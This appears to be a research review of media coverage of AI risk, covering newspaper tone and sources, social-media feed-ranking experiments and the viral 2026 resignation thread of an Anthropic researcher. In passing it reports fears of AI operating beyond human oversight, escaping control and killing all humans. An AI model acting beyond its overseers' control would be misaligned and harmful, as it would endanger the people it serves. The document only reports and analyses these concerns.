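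Magalhães also makes a criticism that neither of the usual complaints covers. He argues that the newspapers served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. On this view, predictions of doom and predictions of abundance are both at fault because they leave the public with nothing to decide.

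*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-analysis firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets between January and June 2026. Positive articles still outnumbered negative ones, but their share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. The sample also grew from 37 countries and territories to 45, which may account for some of the change.

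Sanchis attributes the increase in negative coverage to cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. More talk of extinction was apparently not the cause. "AI as an existential threat" was one of 16 narratives that CARMA tracked, but it wasn't among the top four, which were AI as a "productivity miracle", the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race. AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but more immediate dangers, led by cybercrime, overtook it in the first half of 2026. Of these risks, it is the closest to loss of control, but it is a wider category than existential risk, since it could include a bank that lets software refuse loans without a human check.

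The topic researchers choose also affects the tone they find. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports on 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies, of which 47% were positive and 32% neutral. We can infer very little from a sample limited to business stories about how the same newspapers cover existential risk.

### Who is quoted

A newspaper can change the mix of views in its coverage without changing its topics, by choosing different sources. In the three US newspapers, an article's tone varied greatly with the sources it cited. The table groups the articles by whether their sources had a stake in the AI product discussed, as its developers or sellers do.

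| Sources in the article | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

University researchers building a system counted as having a stake in it, and they too were more positive about their own work. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still emphasised drawbacks, often because the journalists gave their own criticism, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

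Articles that cite developers may be more optimistic because developers persuade journalists to be optimistic, or because the event being covered determines both the sources and the tone. For example, a reporter writing about a new product calls the company that made it, while a reporter writing about a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare articles about the same event that cite different people.

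Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and 56% of those articles mainly emphasised costs. Politicians and officials appeared in 35 articles, 63% of which mainly emphasised costs. Activists appeared in only eight, seven of which emphasised costs. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest therefore joins a group that newspapers used as a source of criticism well before the September 2026 resignation.

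Company sources have been prominent for years. According to the Reuters Institute, 33% of the sources in British coverage from 2018 came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Business still appears to dominate in the CARMA figures for the first half of 2026, with chief executives making up 30% of the main commentators and other senior executives another 25%. Regulators accounted for 22%, academics 14%, and non-governmental organisations and think tanks only 3%. Articles with comments from chief executives were the most positive.

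Some AI executives also warn of catastrophe, so this choice of sources may not favour reassurance as much as it seems to. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, compared with 33% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 27% for Elon Musk. In the first half of 2026, Amodei's share was 17%. Sanchis links the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls, and describes Amodei as warning of catastrophic risks.

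Amodei's estimate of the risk is moderate by the standards of this debate, so his prominence, like Hinton's, could make moderate estimates more visible than predictions of near-certain doom. But CARMA's figures do not show how often journalists quoted his estimate, and articles about his quarrel with the Pentagon may not have mentioned it.

If 14% of commentators are academics and 55% are executives, readers hear mainly from people who run companies. Some executives trained as researchers, and many researchers work in industry, but there is no reason to expect chief executives' public statements to match the distribution of opinion among people who publish AI research.

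### Volume and prominence

The number of articles about extinction can rise steeply even if their share of AI coverage stays the same. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers between June 2022 and May 2023, with 273 from the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 from the six months after. If extinction had made up a constant 3% of articles throughout, a reader would still have seen about five times as many of them after the release. That reader could sincerely report a large increase in extinction coverage that a researcher looking only at percentages would miss.

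The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents (events in which AI caused harm) and hazards (events that could have led to harm). The number of reported incidents has grown, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the data, found that they remained a stable share of all AI events in the news. According to the OECD website, their share of AI news has fallen.

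Averages over long periods also hide bursts of coverage. The roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk in the 27-country study cover 34 months, an average of 35 a month. Suppose a third of them appeared in May and June 2023, around the time of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Those two months would then average nearly 200 articles each, and the other months about 25. The share for the whole period would still be 7.2%, but people who followed the news that spring would remember existential risk as a much more common topic than that figure suggests.

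Readership can change the picture even more. If $r_i$ is the number of people who read article $i$, and $E$ is the set of articles about extinction, their share of all reading is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in E} r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The content analyses do not weight articles by readership, so they do not measure how much of what people read about AI concerns extinction. Suppose that 3 of 100 articles about AI concern extinction, and that the other 97 have 5,000 readers each. The 3 articles account for 38% of reading if they have 100,000 readers each, but only 0.6% if they have 1,000 each. This calculation counts a person who reads only the first line the same as one who finishes the article.

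Because many people see only the headline, Sanguinetti and Palomo measured what they call AI anxiety in headlines by combining nine features into a single index. A headline scores higher if, for example, it makes AI the subject of the sentence, describes it as doing something human, refers to an uncertain future or names few real people and places. The index also includes references to negative scenarios, such as AI escaping human control.

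After ChatGPT's release, the anxiety index rose by 10.6% overall. It fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers but rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers with little experience of the subject rushed into covering it. *Münchner Merkur* published more than 37 times as many AI headlines as before and *Manchester Evening News* 27 times as many, and the index rose in both.

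The 61.4% figure for the group probably exaggerates the change in individual newspapers. In the four regional papers with reported increases, the index rose by 16% to 59%. The group figure can be higher than all of these because the mix of papers changed. Before ChatGPT, most of the regional headlines came from *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the least anxious headlines of the ten newspapers. Afterwards, a larger share came from papers with more anxious headlines, which would have raised the average even if no paper had changed its style.

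The index is also a poor measure of extinction coverage in particular. A headline about whether ChatGPT will do your homework might score highly without hinting at catastrophe. Positive headlines also outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, although the gap narrowed. The study does show that headlines should be measured separately, since national newspapers used more pronouns and more references to an uncertain future in their headlines even as their overall anxiety score fell.

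### Coverage since September 2026

Most of these samples are old by the standards of AI. The sample from three US newspapers ends in June 2022, Magalhães and Smit's in September 2023, both of Allaham and colleagues' in October 2024, and CARMA's in June 2026. All of them predate the resignation post of September 2026 and the coverage that Bode and Marcus attacked. No one seems to have published a count of the articles that followed the post.

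*The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026) is the most recent study of AI news, and its subtitle refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage. The study used a language model to judge whether each story represented AI positively, negatively or neutrally, and phrased the question in two ways, which helps check that the answers do not depend on the wording. But a story about copyright can be labeled negative as easily as one about extinction, so a cautionary tone is not evidence that coverage focuses on extinction.

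The OECD's monitor is still collecting reports, so it could show whether attention to AI incidents changed after September. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted earlier reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and traced which were gaining or losing coverage. Human extinction cannot appear among the incidents because it has not happened. A dispute over what one researcher predicted is also largely outside the monitor's scope.

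To test whether the press exaggerated in September 2026, researchers would have to collect articles from before and after the post, including those behind paywalls. They would need to code whether each article endorsed, reported or mocked the prediction, and what probability it gave. They would also need audience figures, because a few television interviews may have reached more people than hundreds of newspaper articles.

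## Experiments on social-media ranking

In experiments on party politics, engagement-based ranking usually showed people angrier and more political posts than a chronological feed did. It had much less effect on their opinions, and several experiments detected none. Ranking could therefore distort the mix of AI posts people see, but there is less reason to expect it to change their opinions about AI.

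### What engagement-based ranking promotes

The amplification measure described earlier, which subtracts post counts, comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 American users would have seen in the ranked feed and the first ten in a chronological one. The users then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

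In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan, by 0.24 standard deviations. The algorithm strengthened an angry tone that was already common in the chronological feed, largely because of the accounts users had chosen to follow.

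To test the claim that platforms only give people what they want, the auditors asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18). At least for politics, then, a reaction to a post is a poor sign that someone wants to see similar posts.

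The audit found no sign of a filter bubble, a feed that shows people only their own side. Tweets from the other side rose from 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one, while tweets from the user's own side barely changed. But users felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

Ranking also changes whose posts people see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in users' ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. The categories in this table overlap because an activist's post can also be conservative or liberal.

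| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The share of posts from news organisations changed the most, falling by more than half. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm mostly gave more exposure to posts that were already popular.

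X does not let outsiders alter its algorithm, but Bluesky, a smaller and left-leaning rival, lets anyone build a feed. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. Of the 2,000 users, 1,475 completed the experiment.

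Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports an increase of 57.3% after the election. The same algorithm therefore had a stronger effect when politics became more heated, so a measurement from a quiet month could understate its effect during a controversy.

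To measure distortion directly, Brady and colleagues also compared all three feeds with a sample of about six million English-language posts from the whole platform. The chronological feed closely matched the sample, while the engagement-based feed contained far more outrage and politics than the sample did. However, like any chronological feed, the sample overrepresents people who post a lot.

Most of the extra hostility came from accounts the user did not follow. At its peak, the share of toxic posts was 15.8% among posts the algorithm chose from outside the user's network for their popularity, and 10.0% among posts from accounts the user followed. This supports the theoretical point that extreme posts reach moderate readers when a feed uses some people's reactions to decide what others see.

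Other evidence suggests that extreme posts do not always draw more reactions. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X had already selected these posts, so the moderate ones may have been unusually engaging. In the Bluesky experiment, hardly anyone reacted to toxic or highly charged posts. Kellogg Insight attributes most of the reactions to small fringe groups, whose activity the algorithm then treats as a sign of general interest.

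### Experiments that changed opinions

Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostile political content people saw on X. In July and August 2024, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, and 1,256 completed the ten-day experiment. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

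The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, and for others it added hostile posts from their own political side. The control groups kept X's ordinary ranked feed, so the experiment does not compare ranked and chronological feeds. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

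Participants who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), so we can't tell whether adding hostile posts has a stronger effect than removing them. People reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feeds, but not in the survey afterwards.

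Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Since 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, the experiment tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were:

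- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching the algorithm on shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events combined, while switching it off shifted them by only 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 3,760 people took part in the test of switching off and only about 1,200 in the test of switching on, so a small sample can't explain the smaller shift.

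Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off after years of use therefore still see posts from accounts they found through it.

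But people who had chosen the chronological feed were already older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out that it came from differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

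### Experiments that found no effect

The best-known null results come from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Stray and colleagues' summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the researchers gave people chronological feeds, reduced reshared posts, demoted sources that matched users' politics or removed political advertisements. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, so the null result does not mean the intervention failed to reach them.

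Stray and colleagues also cite experiments on YouTube recommendations, in which short-term exposure to filter bubbles had limited effects on polarisation. They group these with studies of simulated platforms, whose results they consider inconclusive and perhaps unrepresentative of ordinary use. Results from a short session of watching videos are weak evidence about the effects of months of recommendations.

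*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which came out before the X and Bluesky results, argued that public intellectuals and journalists often made claims about social media that went well beyond the evidence. It listed as a common misperception the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. The newer experiments weaken its argument about exposure, since ranking increased outrage on Bluesky, but they weaken its argument about broader social problems less, because the effects on attitudes are still small.

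### Beliefs about other people

A feed could also affect what people believe about each other. Brady and colleagues asked participants what share of Bluesky posts were political or toxic, and compared the answers with the actual shares. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of political posts by about 37 percentage points and the share of toxic posts by about 33. The engagement-based feed contained more of both, but people who used it gave estimates 3 or 4 points lower.

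Participants greatly overestimated how much conflict there was, whichever feed they had, and the ranking changed that error only slightly. This fits poorly with the assumption that people judge how common a view is by how often they see it. Perhaps a few memorable posts matter more than the exact number, or people's estimates reflect an impression of social media they formed elsewhere.

Ranking had a clearer effect on beliefs about other people's feelings. Participants with the engagement-based feed thought people in their own network were more hostile towards the other party, especially after the election. They also thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which made their estimates less accurate. William Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract angry replies, and readers conclude from these that the community disapproves.

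The participants' own opinions hardly changed. On six issues, including abortion and gun control, the engagement-based feed made people's views less than half a point more extreme on a 100-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's beliefs about what others think can therefore shift while their own opinions stay the same. The direction of the shift is also hard to predict, so people who see more predictions of AI doom will not necessarily conclude that more people believe them.

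Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, studied beliefs about facts as well as opinions. Five hundred Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including social-media regulation, religion and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, read a feed of three posts per topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers used the votes from the first group to fill the feeds in five ways:

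- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides ("bridging")
- by how much the posts were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs ("intelligence-based").

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* found that the feed that ranked posts by approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, though readers rated its posts as more insightful. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did.

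*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) concludes that small algorithmic changes can have large effects. However, the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable to finding such effects. Participants read three posts with arguments on exactly the questions they were about to answer, saw no other posts, and answered straight away. On a real platform, those posts would compete with unrelated ones for attention, and users would not be asked for their opinions afterwards.

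### Alternative rankings as remedies

The largest test of alternatives to engagement-based ranking is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a field experiment by Stray and colleagues. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment covered 9,386 users, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings as a control group. Each of the others got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

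| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties |
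| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics |

On average, the five alternative rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees out of 100. On a wider index of hostility between the parties, the effect was 0.03 standard deviations. Only the second and fifth rankings had statistically significant effects individually, each a little over 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news, not even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

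Time spent on the platforms changed little. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Platforms may be reluctant to adopt a feed that people like less, even if people spend as much time on it.

Brady and colleagues' third feed on Bluesky suggests that users do not always object. It penalised people who posted unusually often about politics and showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight presents it as a way of giving users a more equal voice without making decisions about content, but the scoring formula also penalised toxic political posts and favoured constructive ones. Penalising frequent posters also had a drawback, because on average they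 wrote more constructive posts as well as more toxic ones.

Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. The Twitter auditors simulated this with the tweets they had already collected, and it reduced anger and partisanship. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side remained. A platform that followed users' stated wishes might therefore give them a calmer feed with less disagreement.

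*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* proposes a change to X's formula for scoring posts. The formula adds up predicted reactions, so a lack of expected replies can be offset by many expected likes. The proposed "gate" would limit a post's exposure until the algorithm predicts enough replies and quotes, on the assumption that these take more thought than a like. In simulations with posts from the 2024 election, the gate shifted exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement, whereas changing the weights of the reactions had little effect or made the problem worse.

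Assuming that replies are thoughtful is risky for a subject that makes people angry. In 2023 X weighted a predicted reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5. In the invented example from the theory discussion, the doom post's two angry replies would add 27 points, while the moderate post's four likes would add 2. The lower reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026 would reduce the doom post's advantage but not remove it. The gate would not help either, since the doom post gets replies and the moderate post gets none.

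### Why the results differ

The effects on attitudes range from zero to about an eighth of a standard deviation, partly because the experiments tested different changes and used different questions.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | Seven weeks | None detected |
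| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | Seven weeks | More conservative by 0.12 standard deviations |
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement-based instead of chronological | Eight weeks | Views no more extreme |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

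The asymmetry between switching an algorithm on and switching it off could reconcile the results in the first three rows. It doesn't explain the fourth, because Bluesky's default feed is chronological, so the engagement-based feed was probably new to many participants. A more likely explanation is that Gauthier and colleagues measured whether opinions moved in one direction, while Brady and colleagues measured whether they moved towards either extreme. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, so it could move opinions in one direction. An algorithm that favours angry posts from both sides might push people in opposite directions, or annoy them without changing their opinions.

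The targeted experiments in the last two rows affected hostility between the parties, but the chronological feeds did not. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. For instance, it shows fewer posts from angry strangers but more from the activists who post most often. Removing only hostile posts avoids this problem.

The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the X experiment, participants' views on current events changed but their party allegiance did not. Party allegiance is part of many people's identity and rarely changes within weeks, while a view about last month's news may rest on a handful of posts.

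Some of the null results may also reflect effects too small for the experiments to detect. Researchers would need about 35,000 people, split into two equal groups and compared once, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Surveying the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces the number needed. An experiment with 1,500 people can rule out a large effect on attitudes, but it could easily miss an effect of 0.03 standard deviations.

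Another, more basic reason to expect modest effects is that a feed takes up a small part of most people's day. Half of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment spent less than about 20 minutes a day on X in their browser. People also get political information from many other places, and everything else they know influences their views too.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians, journalists and activists would have reason to post differently, and people would see different posts from their friends. The experiments can't measure these effects, so they might underestimate the influence of ranking.

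*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates part of what the experiments miss. The researchers fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then used it to simulate a chronological feed for everyone. In every month of the simulation, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. This could happen without anyone changing their opinions. But the simulation used the same posts, so it leaves out any change in what politicians and journalists would write.

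### What carries over to AI risk

None of these experiments was designed to study posts about AI risk, so they can't show whether a ranked feed contains more predictions of near-certain doom than a chronological one. But some of their findings have little to do with party politics and could well apply to posts about AI. Ranked feeds favoured emotional posts, entertainment, activists and posts that were already popular, and X's ranked feed contained far fewer posts from news organisations. If the same is true for AI, the low share of newspaper articles that mention extinction is a poor guide to what people see on X.

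It is less clear that ranking favours extreme positions on AI. The experiments measured anger, hostility and partisanship, and an angry post about AI need not express a very high or very low p(doom).

The most consistent effect on attitudes was on feelings towards the other political party. This has no obvious counterpart in the AI debate, which does not divide neatly by party. The AI debate does have hostile camps, such as people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up. But most of the public belongs to neither camp, and a post that makes one camp despise the other may mean nothing to them.

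On the other hand, opinions about AI may be easier to change than party allegiance. Most people have held them for only a few years, and many don't consider them part of their identity. They resemble the views on current events that shifted in the X experiment. The effect of following accounts could also apply to AI. Someone who discovers a campaigner through a viral warning and then follows them will keep seeing warnings after that post has disappeared. Experiments that show people warnings about AI can test whether the warnings are persuasive, but not whether a feed would have shown them to those people.

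The remedies carry over less well, because their designers wanted to reduce hostility between parties rather than match the mix of views that people hold. A filter for toxic posts would let through a polite prediction of extinction. A penalty for frequent posters would affect AI researchers who post every day as well as cranks. Adding news would bring in coverage that seldom mentions extinction. For bridging, a platform would first have to choose which groups to bridge. If it chose people who fear extinction and people who dismiss it, moderate posts would rank highest, even if one group was right.

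Intelligence-based ranking, which aims at accuracy, could work for forecasts that people can check, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test by next June. But nobody can score a prediction of extinction in time to adjust the ranking, so the algorithm would have to use forecasters' records on other questions.

Researchers could use existing methods to measure how much ranking amplifies extreme positions on AI. Gauthier and colleagues' extension recorded nearly 270,000 posts in the summer of 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction. If 1% of those posts were about AI, researchers could sort about 2,700 posts by the probability of catastrophe they express and compare the ranked and chronological feeds. The result would describe X in 2023. X has since replaced the model that predicts users' reactions, so researchers would need new recordings to explain how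 AI posts spread in September 2026.

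## AI-risk posts online and the resignation that went viral in September 2026

When the AI researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his resignation thread on X drew about 28 times as many views as the more viewed of two similar earlier posts. Several explanations fit the public facts, and only X has the data to tell which are right. Studies of ordinary posts about AI help a little, because they show which subjects people respond to, but they barely cover extinction.

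### Which AI posts draw reactions

In February 2017, nearly six years before ChatGPT, few people outside the technology industry had joined the debate about AI, and tweets about AI were mostly positive. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) compared about 200,000 tweets from general users with tweets from 9,851 people they classed as AI experts. The experts' tweets averaged 3.3 retweets and 5.0 likes, against 1.5 of each for general users. The experts used more negative words than general users, but also more positive ones. They also had more followers, which alone could explain the extra retweets.

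In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected about 270,000 Reddit posts and comments on AI, written between November 2022 and April 2026 in 26 communities for teachers, students and academics. They sorted these into 17 themes and used a language model to score the tone of each text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The more negative a theme was, the more comments its posts tended to draw (rank correlation −0.72).

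| Theme | Median tone | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday reactions to AI in the classroom | −0.61 | 37.5 |
| Catching and punishing cheats | −0.56 | 35.5 |
| AI replacing whole professions | −0.41 | 8.0 |
| Choosing a degree | +0.13 | 4.4 |
| Choosing AI tools | +0.17 | 4.7 |

Posts about AI replacing whole professions were negative but drew only half the average number of comments. Posts in which people worried about their own careers drew an average of 21.4 comments. Yüce and colleagues think the difference is immediacy, since people have to answer an accusation of cheating but not a general fear about society. If that is right, an abstract post about human extinction should draw few comments, while a post in which somebody gives up a job over that risk might draw more.

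The correlation doesn't prove that negativity causes discussion. The tone scores include the comments, so a long argument can make a theme look both busy and negative. The themes also overlap, and two human coders chose the same theme for only 43% of the posts they checked. Teachers discussing homework may also behave differently from people discussing catastrophic AI risk. There seem to be no comparable studies of AI-risk videos on YouTube and TikTok.

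### What Coxon wrote

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He posted seven tweets on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. In the first, he announced that he had resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

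News outlets most often quoted the claim in his third tweet that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He wrote that this was not a marketing stunt. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they must win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down. He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged researchers at the labs to consider speaking up.

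Coxon's thread did not give a p(doom). He wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and described a way to avoid it, so he was not predicting near-certain extinction. News stories about the thread soon included an estimate of over 10%, which came from his colleague Evan Hubinger and is close to Geoffrey Hinton's. The message that reached so many people had an alarming tone, but the risk it described was moderate by the standards of AI researchers who worry about extinction.

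### How many people saw it

Coxon's thread had over 115 million views about a day after he posted it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million on 13 September, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reported 173 million on 25 September. About two thirds of the views therefore came in the first day or so and nearly all within five days, while the news coverage lasted for weeks.

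Lichtenberg compared the thread with two earlier resignation posts.

| Author | Employer | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | 173 million in 17 days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the quoted parts differ. Leike criticized a company's priorities, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Neither is as blunt as saying that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone, so the wording may explain some of the difference in reach.

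A view is also a weak measure of attention. When Twitter (now X) introduced public view counts in December 2022, it counted a view whenever a logged-in user saw a post, whether in a feed, in search results or on a profile. The author's own views counted, and a person who saw the post on both a computer and a phone could count twice. X may have changed the details since, but a view has never required anyone to read a post, click on it or agree with it.

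Journalists and bloggers nevertheless treated the number of views as the number of people. Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts", and Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, wrote that more than a hundred million people had read the post within a day. X had only about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). If each of the first 115 million views had come from a different person, the thread would have reached the equivalent of nine tenths of those users. If the average account saw it three times, 173 million views would have come from about 58 million accounts.

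X also counts views separately for each post in a thread. The reported totals appear to belong to the first post, which mentions neither extinction nor the end of the decade. Nobody outside X knows how many users scrolled down to the third post. Many people probably first saw its claim in a news story or a screenshot.

### From X to newspapers and television

Coxon had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted his thread on X, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. On 9 September, PBS published *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon spoke to Axios, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. He gave interviews to *Wired* and *Time* within days, and later to Fox News.

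Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger wrote on the same night that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, added that concern generally rose with seniority. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to paddo, Amodei also published a plan to keep building.

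On 9 September, Hinton was asked about Hubinger's number on the BBC programme *Newsnight* and called it "not unreasonable". Ball recounts that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god".

The number also changed slightly on the way. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger meant the next ten years. In paddo's summary, Hubinger's estimate became over 10% "this decade". Axios opened its article by describing all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans this decade. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be a chance of only about 4% over four:

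$$1-0.9^{4/10}\approx 4.1\%$$

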